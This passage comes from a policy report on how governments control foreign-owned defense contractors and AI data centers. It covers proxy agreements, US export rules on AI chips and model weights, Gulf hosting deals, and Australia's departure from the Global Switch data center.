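| Selling the business or its capital assets | Proxy holders, with the owner's consent |
| Merger, reorganization or dissolution | Proxy holders, with the owner's consent |
| Filing for bankruptcy | Proxy holders, with the owner's consent |
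| Selling the owner's shares | Owner, after telling DCSA |

The owner can also start the actions that need its consent. If it asks in writing for a merger or dissolution, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to approve it, in line with US law. If the French engineering group from the earlier example owned its American radar company under a proxy agreement, it could have the company dissolved even though it could not choose the company's head of research.

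### What the owner can learn

The owner can receive reports on the company's finances and operating results, in a format that DCSA accepts. It can send written questions about them, and the company answers through the proxy holders. The proxy holders also hire an independent auditor every year and forward the audit to the owner after removing anything the owner may not see.

Proxy holders meet the owner once a year, or more often if they all agree. They can call extra meetings about the decisions that need the owner's consent. DCSA approves each agenda in advance. The owner's suggestions are not binding.

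A designated proxy holder must approve business visits between the company's staff and the owner's, including visits abroad. Purely social meetings away from the company don't need approval, but staff must report them afterward. If a proxy holder thinks the owner has tried to exert forbidden influence, even by email, the proxy holders must tell DCSA immediately.

### Why the company must be able to stand alone

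An owner without votes could still direct a company that relied on it for money or computer systems. If the French group paid the radar company's wages, it could stop paying them when the proxy holders rejected its instructions. The Defense Department therefore has to find that the company is financially self-reliant and viable as a business before accepting a proxy agreement.

The company also has to keep its staff and premises separate from the owner's. DCSA must approve any shared employees and most services between the two businesses. The owner's other businesses may not recruit the company's employees without permission from the company's government security committee. This committee consists of the proxy holders and any company officers on the board who have security clearances. The two sides can still trade on market terms if a majority of the committee approves.

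### What a voting trust changes

DCSA describes proxy agreements and voting trusts as "substantially identical". Trustees need the same qualifications as proxy holders, have the same freedom to vote, and must get the owner's consent for the same major decisions. Under a voting trust, however, the owner also transfers legal title to the shares, so the trustees become the shareholders of record.

Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps title to its shares and can still sell or pledge them. It deposits the share certificates with the proxy holders, and each certificate carries a notice to buyers that someone else holds the votes. A voting trust could make it harder for the owner's home government to seize the votes, because the owner no longer holds the shares in its own name. The extra protection is probably small, since proxy holders already have a duty to refuse instructions from the owner.

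### Comparison with a special security agreement

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement or voting trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Owner votes its shares and has a minority of the board | Approved US citizens vote the shares and choose the board |
| Sensitive information | Top secret and other proscribed information may need separate approval | No extra limit |
| Cost | Outside directors, security staff and compliance plans | Similar staff and plans, plus systems and services the company could otherwise share with its owner |
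| Usefulness to the owner | Can help run the business and combine it with others | Mainly a financial investment |

FISWG (2025), a group for industrial security staff in Florida, pairs special security agreements with work classified as secret and proxy agreements with work classified as top secret. This is only a rough guide because of the exemption for companies with parents in certain allied countries. A British owner therefore has less reason than an Italian owner to accept a proxy board.

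### Leonardo DRS

Leonardo, an Italian defense group then called Finmeccanica, bought DRS in 2008. DRS makes sensors, radars and power systems for the US military. Leonardo now owns about 72% of DRS, and public investors hold the rest. Italy's economy ministry owns about 30% of Leonardo.

According to Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Defense Department let the company operate under an interim version of its proxy agreement in February 2021. The interim terms lasted four years, until DCSA approved the final version in March 2025.

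The final version gives Leonardo considerably more influence than the template would:

| Subject | DCSA's template | Leonardo DRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of proxy holders | At least three | At least five |
| Successors | Remaining proxy holders nominate, and the owner can veto | Owner's US holding company appoints, and DCSA approves newcomers |
| Length of service | No fixed term | Three-year terms that the owner can renew without DCSA's approval |
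| Other directors | Proxy holders choose freely | Proxy holders choose the chief executive and up to three others from the owner's candidates |
| Purchases and sales of businesses | Owner must approve sales | Owner must approve either kind above 2% of the previous year's revenue, or above 5% in total for the year |
| Group policies | No general duty to follow them | DRS follows Leonardo's policies where the agreement and US law allow |

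A 2023 briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, lists having no inside directors as a feature of proxy agreements. The Leonardo DRS agreement, however, allows a person with past or current ties to Leonardo to join the board if DCSA approves in advance. Proxy holders must still make up at least half the board. Leonardo DRS (2026) nominated nine people for the board at its 2026 annual meeting, which fits a board of five proxy holders, the chief executive and three others.

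Some of these differences follow from the public listing. For example, Leonardo has to include DRS in its own accounts, so DRS may use the same auditor if the government security committee sees no unmanageable risk. The power to reappoint proxy holders is harder to justify by the listing, because a public company does not need its foreign owner to decide who stays on the proxy board.

DRS has not moved to a special security agreement. Because Italy is not among the exempt countries, the switch could require separate approval before DRS received top secret information.

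### QinetiQ North America

QinetiQ is a British defense technology company. Its American business, QinetiQ North America, told the U.S. Senate in a lobbying disclosure that a government-approved proxy agreement limited its parent's control and influence. It added that the parent had not paid for any of its lobbying.

QinetiQ first sold a large part of this business. The SI Organization, an American contractor, bought the services division on May 27, 2014 for $165 million plus up to $50 million more, according to SRZ's *The SI Organization Buys QinetiQ’s U.S. Services Division* (2014). QinetiQ explained in its annual report that the division was too small to benefit from economies of scale but too large to bid for contracts reserved for small businesses. QinetiQ did not mention the proxy agreement in this explanation, though a division that had to operate separately from its parent would have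 had fewer ways to share costs.

In December 2019 QinetiQ bought MTEQ, an American sensor company. Inside Defense reported that the purchase more than doubled the size of QinetiQ's US operations. In July 2020 a special security agreement replaced the proxy agreement and covered MTEQ too.

QinetiQ (2020) said it made the change to put its US defense businesses under one company and one brand, form joint teams to bid for contracts, and draw on investment from the whole group. QinetiQ's chief executive and finance chief joined the six-member board of the new US company. Under the template proxy agreement, their jobs with the owner would have barred them from the board unless the proxy holders had appointed them and DCSA had allowed it.

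The law that exempted companies with British parents from separate approval took effect less than three months after the announcement. QinetiQ did not cite the exemption, but it removed one of the main advantages of keeping a proxy board. Without the board, the company could work more closely with its owner, and the exemption would soon reduce the limits on the contracts it could perform.

### Global Crossing

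The government used a different arrangement for Global Crossing, a telecommunications company whose fiber network reached 27 countries. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. That August, Hutchison Telecommunications of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia of Singapore agreed to pay $125 million each for a combined 61.5% of it.

The Pentagon and the FBI feared that Hutchison might have ties to China's government that would compromise the network, according to WilmerHale (2003). Hutchison withdrew on April 30, 2003, and ST Telemedia (2003), a Singapore company, announced that it would take over Hutchison's share and invest the full $250 million. Some officials objected to ST Telemedia as well. The Defense Department would oppose the sale, according to a leaked memo cited by Converge Digest.

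ST Telemedia ultimately belonged to Singapore's government. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003) records an objection from IDT, another carrier, that ST Telemedia's chairman was also the top civil servant in Singapore's home affairs ministry. ST Telemedia's general counsel certified that the government did not influence the company's commercial policy. The FCC found no credible evidence that the company received special benefits from government ownership, and concluded that a separate agreement with US security agencies addressed the national security concerns. It approved the purchase in October 2003, and the deal took effect on December 9, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003).

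The security agreement in Global Crossing's *Exhibit 10.13* was not a proxy agreement. ST Telemedia kept its votes and nominated eight of the ten directors. Half of its nominees had to be "security directors", US citizens who held or applied for security clearances and met the stock exchange's test of independence. The FBI and the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments could each reject a candidate within 30 days.

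One of the security directors had to approve new servers, routers and operating software for the network, unless the company and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on simpler rules. A security director also had to attend any board meeting that affected the agreement, except in an emergency when all the security directors' posts were vacant.

Other conditions concerned people and machines:

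- Only operating centers in the United States could control the US network, unless the agencies agreed otherwise.
- The company had to store US communications and customer records in the United States.
- An outside firm had to screen staff who could monitor communications, and the agencies could reject them.
- The company could not give this data to a foreign government without permission from the Justice Department or a US court.
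- The Department of Homeland Security could object before the company outsourced sensitive functions.

ST Telemedia therefore kept more commercial power than a proxy agreement would have allowed, but the government placed tighter controls on equipment and network access. Those controls are closer to what a tenant would want from a company that runs its servers.

Converge Digest lists Pete Aldridge, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, and ST Telemedia's chief executive as directors on Global Crossing's new board. By August 2007, ST Telemedia had raised its stake in the company to 66.2% (ST Telemedia, 2007). Level 3 Communications, an American network company, bought Global Crossing in 2011 to gain its international network and save money by combining the two businesses.

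### The case against proxy boards

Proxy holders must keep the owner at a distance while protecting its economic interests. These duties conflict when security costs money. If the radar company needed a separate computer network that cost a year's profit, the owner would lose its dividend.

The template requires proxy holders to act in the US national interest first, and to serve the company and its shareholders only where the two are consistent. This settles clear cases, but proxy holders still have to judge how much protection is enough. An owner that thinks they have spent too much on protection can ask DCSA to remove them. DCSA can refuse, so the threat of removal is fairly weak under the template. The owner has more influence at Leonardo DRS, because a proxy holder who wants another term needs its support.

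A proxy board also leaves the owner with some control over new capital. Under the template, proxy holders can pledge assets to pay for improvements and vote to issue more stock. But they can't make the owner invest, and outside investors may hesitate to join a company that its main owner can dissolve. Leonardo DRS also needs its main owner's consent for debt that would exceed the target in its operating plan, although its own board approves that plan.

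The owner's powers are easier to defend as protection for its investment. Few companies would put money into a business if strangers could sell or merge it without their consent. Refusing to approve a loan also gives the owner no access to secrets, though it could leave the company unable to buy the equipment it needs.

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a board sees little of daily security. The template requires four meetings a year, and a proxy holder need attend only half of those to which they are formally called, so attending two could be enough. Between meetings, proxy holders depend on records and on what the company's staff tell them.

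Supporters can answer that the facility security officer does the daily work, and that managers can't dismiss that officer without the consent of the security committee's chair. In *FOCI Outside Directors, Proxy Holders, and Voting Trustees*, the Defense Security Service (now DCSA) expects proxy holders to enforce the agreement, check that the security plans work and report attempted violations. The agency also held annual conferences to prepare them for the role.

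Shutting out the owner does not protect a company from other attackers. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that hackers linked to China's military had spent about three years in QinetiQ North America's networks and taken much of its research.

There is little public evidence of how often proxy boards fail at their main task. GAO's inspection figures do not separate sites under proxy boards from other cleared sites, and the long duration of the Leonardo DRS agreement does not prove that it worked.

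After a serious breach, the government can cancel the company's classified contracts or move them to another company at the first company's expense, revoke its clearance, and bar it from all government contracts. These penalties give an owner good reason to comply, but they may be hard to use when the military has no other supplier for a radar it needs.

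## Export rules and Gulf agreements that turn on who owns or uses a data center

The US government has power over foreign data centers mainly through export law, because most large AI facilities run on chips that American companies design. It cannot impose a proxy board, which protects an American company from its foreign owner, on a data center in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia. Export rules once depended mainly on where a chip was going. They now also depend on who owns the company that receives it and, since November 2026, on who rents the computing power. For almost two years, the rules also restricted who could store American model weights abroad, but the government never enforced that restriction.

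### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created an export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A developer would have needed a license to send these weights to any other country.

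The bureau could not measure a model's danger directly, so it used the number of operations in its training as a proxy. Developers fix a computing budget before they train a model, and a larger budget generally produces a more capable model. The control excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal them.

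The bureau worried that weights leaked even once could spread worldwide and give a group such as terrorists permanent use of a model. It therefore planned to refuse most license applications unless the weights were going to one of 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

A company could receive the weights in most other countries without a license if its headquarters and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) were in the United States or a listed partner country, and if it took certain security measures. The exception did not extend to data centers in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Microsoft could therefore have stored a frontier model in its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, while G42 would have needed a license to do the same and would probably not have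 received one.

#### Approved operators and their security duties

The rule also offered two kinds of approval to data center operators that wanted large numbers of advanced chips. Companies from the United States and the listed partners could apply for a universal approval, which let them build in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for a national approval, which covered one country at a time.

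The bureau recognized that one company might own the building, another might guard it and a third might own the chips. The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own approval, and the bureau could demand written assurances from the other companies.

Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines, an applicant for national approval needed a good record on, or a credible plan for, physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries also could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. A developer might want to make a similar ownership check on a host, though the main purpose of this one was to protect chips.

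The approvals limited how much computing power a company could place in a country. An American company with universal approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the listed partners. For national approvals, the bureau set limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The limits would have allowed an operator about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025 and about 320,000 in 2027.

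#### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 15, 2026 as the start date for the basic security duties of approved operators. Neither set of duties took effect in practice. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, in November 2026.

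There is therefore no record of how well a license for weights would have worked. The operations threshold might have become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The ownership test might have lasted longer because it depended on facts about the host and its parent that do not change with each new model.

No rule has replaced the former export control on model weights, so a model's size no longer triggers a license requirement when a developer places its weights in a foreign data center. The developer must still obey general export and sanctions law, which restricts dealings with embargoed countries, companies on the Entity List and certain military users.

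### The headquarters test for chips

The ownership test for chips predates the Diffusion Rule and has stayed in force after that rule ended. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company is located elsewhere. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the government refuses these licenses by default, with some exceptions.

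This test indirectly screens hosts outside the United States. A Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia cannot lawfully buy advanced American chips without a license, so it will struggle to offer developers the machines they need. But because the test applies to the company that receives the chips, it does not cover a Chinese landlord whose tenant is an American cloud provider with its own servers, even though the landlord may have keys to the building.

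The headquarters test had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips in Malaysia could rent them there. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. The bureau repeated that position in 2014. Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, sold this kind of remote access from Southeast Asian data centers.

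### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule is meant to close the rental gap. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, the bureau says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

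The rule works through the chips and does not regulate rental contracts directly. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier gains little by refusing to ask. A supplier or operator has to make these checks:

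1. Find each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent.
2. Look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau.
3. Add up the computing power that the data center provides to the companies covered.
4. Apply for a license if the total is above 12,000,000 TPP and no exemption applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application case by case, which is more lenient than its general presumption against selling chips to the same companies.

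The second check is wider than the test for whether a company needs a license. In the table, the rule applies to customers that rent more than the threshold.

| Customer | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| A company with its headquarters in Shenzhen | License needed |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | License needed, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| A Singapore company that belongs to a Chinese citizen | Unclear, because a person has no headquarters; the supplier has to find out where the company is really run |
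| A Malaysian company with a Malaysian majority owner and a Chinese state fund holding 30% | Probably no license, but the supplier has to check whether the fund has control |
| An American company | No license under this part of the rule |

The headquarters test depends on one company at the top of the ownership chain, so several Chinese minority shareholders might not meet it even if together they held most of the shares. The suspended affiliates rule would add such stakes together, but only for owners on certain restricted lists.

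#### The threshold in chips

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks each hold 72 chips and have a TPP of about 2.9 million, so four racks stay below the threshold and five racks, or 360 chips, exceed it.

This is a small amount of computing power for training a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They could still run a capable model for many users or train an existing model further. The figure is probably low because the rule is meant to restrict both training and running advanced models.

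Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies the threshold to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they exceed it if the operator has linked them. The rule counts unlinked sites separately. They would be poorly suited to training one large model but could serve separate groups of users.

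It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley describes it as the computing power a data center provides to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". An operator with ten Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, would be safe under the first reading but not the second. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping machines for customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest. It also suggests that industry comment on the threshold before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

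#### Existing customers and the exemption for recommendation systems

An operator can also need a license long after its chips arrive. If a data center in Jakarta bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks and later rents most of them to a company from Shenzhen, that change of use is enough to require a license. The requirement can apply even if the operator had no part in the original export.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. The bureau says those that keep serving these customers without one "face future export restrictions". It may have chosen this threat because it had said for years that renting out computing power was lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

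Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products on shopping sites or videos on social media, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a customer can switch the same chips from recommendations to a language model within a day. An operator that promises not to look at its customers' work would have to rely on what they tell it, or on rough signs such as patterns of power use.

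#### Five countries with new license duties

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone who isn't allowed to have them. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

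Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if the government receives the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Over time, this may lead developers in the affected countries to use more American-owned hosts.

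A U.S. headquarters is weak evidence that a host is safe for model weights. A company based in Texas can have a large foreign shareholder, borrow from a foreign bank or rent its building from a foreign landlord, and the exemption would still apply.

### What the rule does for American model weights

The November rule keeps computing power away from Chinese-owned users but does not govern who may hold American weights. If an American developer rents 50,000 chips from a host in Brazil, the location of the developer's own headquarters satisfies the test for remote access, and the rule sets no security standard for the weights the developer brings.

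The license for the chips could still help, because the government can attach conditions when it approves a shipment to a Brazilian company, such as guards, access logs or limits on foreign staff. It has no similar opportunity when the developer later loads a new model onto machines already there, a step the Diffusion Rule would have covered.

The duty to check owners could also produce information useful to the developer. An operator that has to trace its customers may get better at tracing owners generally, and exporters have to ask about the operator itself. But the duty concerns the people who use the machines, while the developer needs to know who owns and maintains them. The rule also gives the developer no right to see what the exporter finds.

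### Chips inside the United States

The rule also does not cover chip sales within the United States. Selling a chip from California to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and the rule's "in-country" transfers are those within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore rent American chips in Virginia in quantities that would require a license in Malaysia, unless another restriction applies to it.

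Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas raised this loophole in a December 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*, he wrote that a data center's location "should not determine whether safeguards on advanced American technology apply". The Commerce Department normally issues export rules, but the Treasury had helped write this one. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Bessent had also criticized Commerce in November for acting too slowly on Megaspeed.

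One reply to Cotton is that American authorities have more power over a data center in Virginia than over one in Malaysia. They can search it with a warrant, question its staff and stop its service, and anyone who smuggles its chips to China commits an export offense. This is a good answer to the fear of smuggling, but these powers do little about remote training, because a Chinese company can train a model in Virginia and may be able to download the result as easily as it could from Malaysia.

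Domestic chip sales are a greater concern for hosting than exports. A Chinese-owned operator in the United States can generally buy advanced chips there without an export license, and a foreign company that builds a new data center may also avoid CFIUS review. The operator could then offer space to an American developer. Few leading developers would knowingly accept, but a small one short of computing power might, especially if the operator signed the lease through a Delaware company.

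Congress could close part of the gap. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The bill could cover foreign customers of data centers in the United States, depending on its final wording and the rules that follow. It would not stop a domestic sale of chips to a foreign-owned host.

### Gulf states as hosts

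The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are US partners outside Country Group D:5, but exporters need a license to send advanced chips to either country. The US government has used those licenses to obtain promises from companies there. Both states own or control large investors in AI and want to become major hosts of data centers, so they are the main test of whether a foreign government's company can be trusted with American technology.

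#### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal gave an American company influence over a foreign host, the reverse of the usual concern that a foreign investor will gain influence over an American one. According to press reports at the time, G42 also agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment.

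Microsoft's influence over G42 is limited because one American director cannot outvote the chairman and the state investor Mubadala, another shareholder. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

The two companies signed what Microsoft calls an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. The full text is not public. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties for a breach through arbitration in London, which would avoid the UAE's courts. He also said a later phase could involve sending model weights to the UAE. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" for the weights, a separate part of the data center with tight limits on who could enter.

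In November 2025 Microsoft put its planned investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. It had already built up computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft said it was using the chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so weights from some American developers are probably already in the country, on machines that Microsoft controls.

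#### Stargate UAE

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and announced plans with the UAE for a five-gigawatt AI campus. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home. These promises concern chips and investment, and the public summary contains no standard for protecting model weights.

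In November 2025, later than the announcement had suggested, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, so a developer cannot tell whether they cover staff, networks or the storage of weights.

#### Humain in Saudi Arabia

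Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state AI company, in May 2025. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. In November 2025, Humain received the same kind of US approval as G42, also for up to 35,000 chips. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company will not buy Huawei equipment.

Humain plans mostly to own data centers and rent them to others, and in November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt site with xAI. In February 2026 it said it had invested $3 billion in xAI, a stake that became SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI. Through Humain, the Saudi state is therefore set to be xAI's landlord and is also a shareholder in its parent company, SpaceX.

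| Project | Owner of the site | Who runs the machines | Stage at the latest announcements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | Microsoft, with some buildings from the G42 company Khazna | Microsoft | In service, with another 200 megawatts due to start opening by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain's data centers | Saudi Public Investment Fund | Humain or its tenants | US approval for chips in November 2025, and a planned site with xAI |

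The column showing who runs the machines matters most for protecting the weights. In the UAE, Microsoft can choose its own administrators and keep the encryption keys. A developer that rented servers run by Humain's staff would have to trust a Saudi state-owned company.

### Whether frontier weights belong in the Gulf

Developers have good reasons to build data centers abroad. They are short of computing power, the Gulf states have cheap energy, land and ample money, and new data centers have become unpopular in parts of the United States. In *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem*, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) recommend partnerships with other countries and also urge American companies and politicians to rebuild trust in AI at home.

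Supporters also argue that the Abu Dhabi campus would be close to many customers. The Commerce Department said it could serve nearly half the world's population from within 2,000 miles. But distance makes little difference to most uses of a language model. Sending a question from Abu Dhabi to a data center in Germany adds roughly a tenth of a second to an answer that may take many seconds to generate. Laws and contracts that require data to stay in the country, and the shortage of capacity elsewhere, are stronger reasons to host there.

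Another argument is that the Gulf states will turn to China if American companies stay away. This argument was weak when the deals began. Jeffrey Kessler, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The argument may become stronger as Chinese production grows, but even then it would be a better reason to sell chips and services to the region than to store the newest weights there.

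In the Diffusion Rule, the bureau accepted that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. But it warned that sending advanced models to any foreign country increased the risk of theft, even if the recipient was a trusted company in an allied state.

The greatest concern in the Gulf is how close the owner is to the government. A private parent company that receives an order from its home state can at least delay, seek legal advice or go to court, but G42's chairman is a senior security official of the state that might give the order. American operators at the site could refuse to help, but the same state controls the police, the borders and the power supply. Microsoft's vault would slow down a technician who wanted to copy the weights, but it would be much less useful against soldiers with time to work on the machines. However, the UAE would lose its supply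 of American chips if it seized the site openly.

The United States' best protection is its power to cut off supplies to the Gulf projects, which need new chips every few years, along with software updates and spare parts. That threat should discourage an open breach, but it is less effective against secret copying, because the government has to discover the theft before it can punish anyone.

G42's earlier links with Chinese technology companies add to the doubt. Its investment in Cerebras cleared a CFIUS review, but outsiders cannot check whether those links have ended. MGX, which G42 co-founded, has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A small stake gives MGX no access to weights, but it may give the UAE commercial information about companies that could become tenants in its data centers.

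Some critics question the motives behind the approvals. In 2025 MGX used $2 billion of digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by Trump's family, to invest in the exchange Binance. The New York Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded this deal for chips, and the White House denied a conflict of interest. Still, the episode makes it harder to treat a license as proof that officials judged a host secure.

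War is a separate danger because a drone strike can force staff to leave a data center that still holds weights. Drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, though the strikes did not give anyone a copy of a model. A developer would need to be able to destroy the encryption keys from another country if staff had to leave.

The politics in Washington have also become less favorable. In August 2025, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to the commerce and state secretaries about American companies moving their AI infrastructure abroad. Nextgov's *Senators call for robust security protocols over US-owned AI datacenters* (2025) reports that they asked for limits on which AI models companies could run in data centers overseas and at home. Such limits would have come closer to regulating the hosting of weights than anything in the November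 2026 rule.

Trump has now moved in the same direction, after promoting the Gulf projects in 2025. He wants to ban American companies from building AI data centers abroad, according to *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026), which takes its title from a remark he made in November 2026. No such ban appears to have taken effect by early December.

The effect of a ban would depend heavily on its wording. G42 is building Stargate UAE and Humain is a Saudi company, so a ban only on construction by American companies might leave both projects alone while stopping Microsoft from building its own sites. Developers that still wanted capacity in the region would then have to rent it from hosts owned by Gulf governments, which would make their weights less secure. Limiting where developers may store their most capable models would avoid that result, but the US government dropped its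 only such rule four days before Hale's report.

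## Ownership rules for data centers in Australia, Europe and US states

Australia and France check a host before certain customers may store sensitive data with it, and the host's owners must remain acceptable for as long as it holds that data. The Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom review purchases of shares in data centers, much as CFIUS does. Florida restricts who may buy large amounts of electricity. None of these governments wrote its rules for model weights, but some of the rules would protect weights along with a customer's other data.

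### Global Switch and the Australian defense department

Global Switch, a data center company based in London, owned two adjoining sites in Ultimo, near the center of Sydney. Australia's defense department and other government agencies kept sensitive files there. In December 2016 its parent company, Aldersgate Investments, sold 49% of Global Switch to a Chinese consortium for A$4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017). Chinese investors owned almost all of the company by 2019.

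Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the government on foreign purchases, attached conditions to the 2016 deal, including that Global Switch run its Australian business as a separate company. Allens (2024), a law firm that worked for Global Switch, explains that the former owner kept legal title to the Australian business while Global Switch kept the economic benefit. This resembles an American voting trust, except that the former owner kept the title.

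The defense department decided to leave anyway. In 2017 it planned to move its data by September 2020, when its ten-year lease ended, at a cost of up to A$200 million. It moved the most sensitive files out in May 2020 but missed the deadline for the rest, which it blamed on the size of its data holdings. iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years* reports that the department extended the lease to September 2025 for A$53.5 million and extended a second lease with the same company for A$8 million.

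In February 2021 the department's secretary, Moriarty (2021), assured Australians that the remaining data was safe. The government had full operational control of it, with guards and cameras on site around the clock and a defense team watching the network. Neither Moriarty nor the press reports describe any theft by the owners. The department may still have been right to leave, since staying meant continuing to pay for heavy protection against its own landlord.

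Four smaller agencies left Global Switch in mid-2022, at a total cost of A$115 million, according to documents cited in iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* (2022). The defense department finished moving out in June 2024, seven years after deciding to leave, and said the data had moved to an Australian-owned data center. The department is now understood to divide its hosting between Canberra Data Centres, an Australian company, and the American cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon, according to iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*.

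The departures may have made the government more dependent on one supplier. In early 2021, a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that one provider already held 79% of the value of current federal data center contracts. Observers widely believed that provider was Canberra Data Centres.

Global Switch agreed in October 2024 to sell its Australian business to HMC Capital, an Australian investment manager. Global Switch (2024) put the price at A$2.12 billion and HMC Capital (2024) at A$1.94 billion. HMC placed the two sites in a new listed fund called DigiCo. In August 2025 the government gave them its highest hosting certification, according to *DigiCo's Sydney data centre becomes 'certified strategic' by Home Affairs* (Pollock, 2025). Agencies may therefore move sensitive data back into the buildings they had spent years leaving. The certification covers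 security as well as ownership, so the change of owner was probably not the only reason for it.

A model developer could move its weights out of a data center much faster than the defense department moved its files, but it would have difficulty finding thousands of chips elsewhere to run them on. A developer with no spare capacity might stay in the data center under a new owner for years, as the department did.

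### Australia's Hosting Certification Framework

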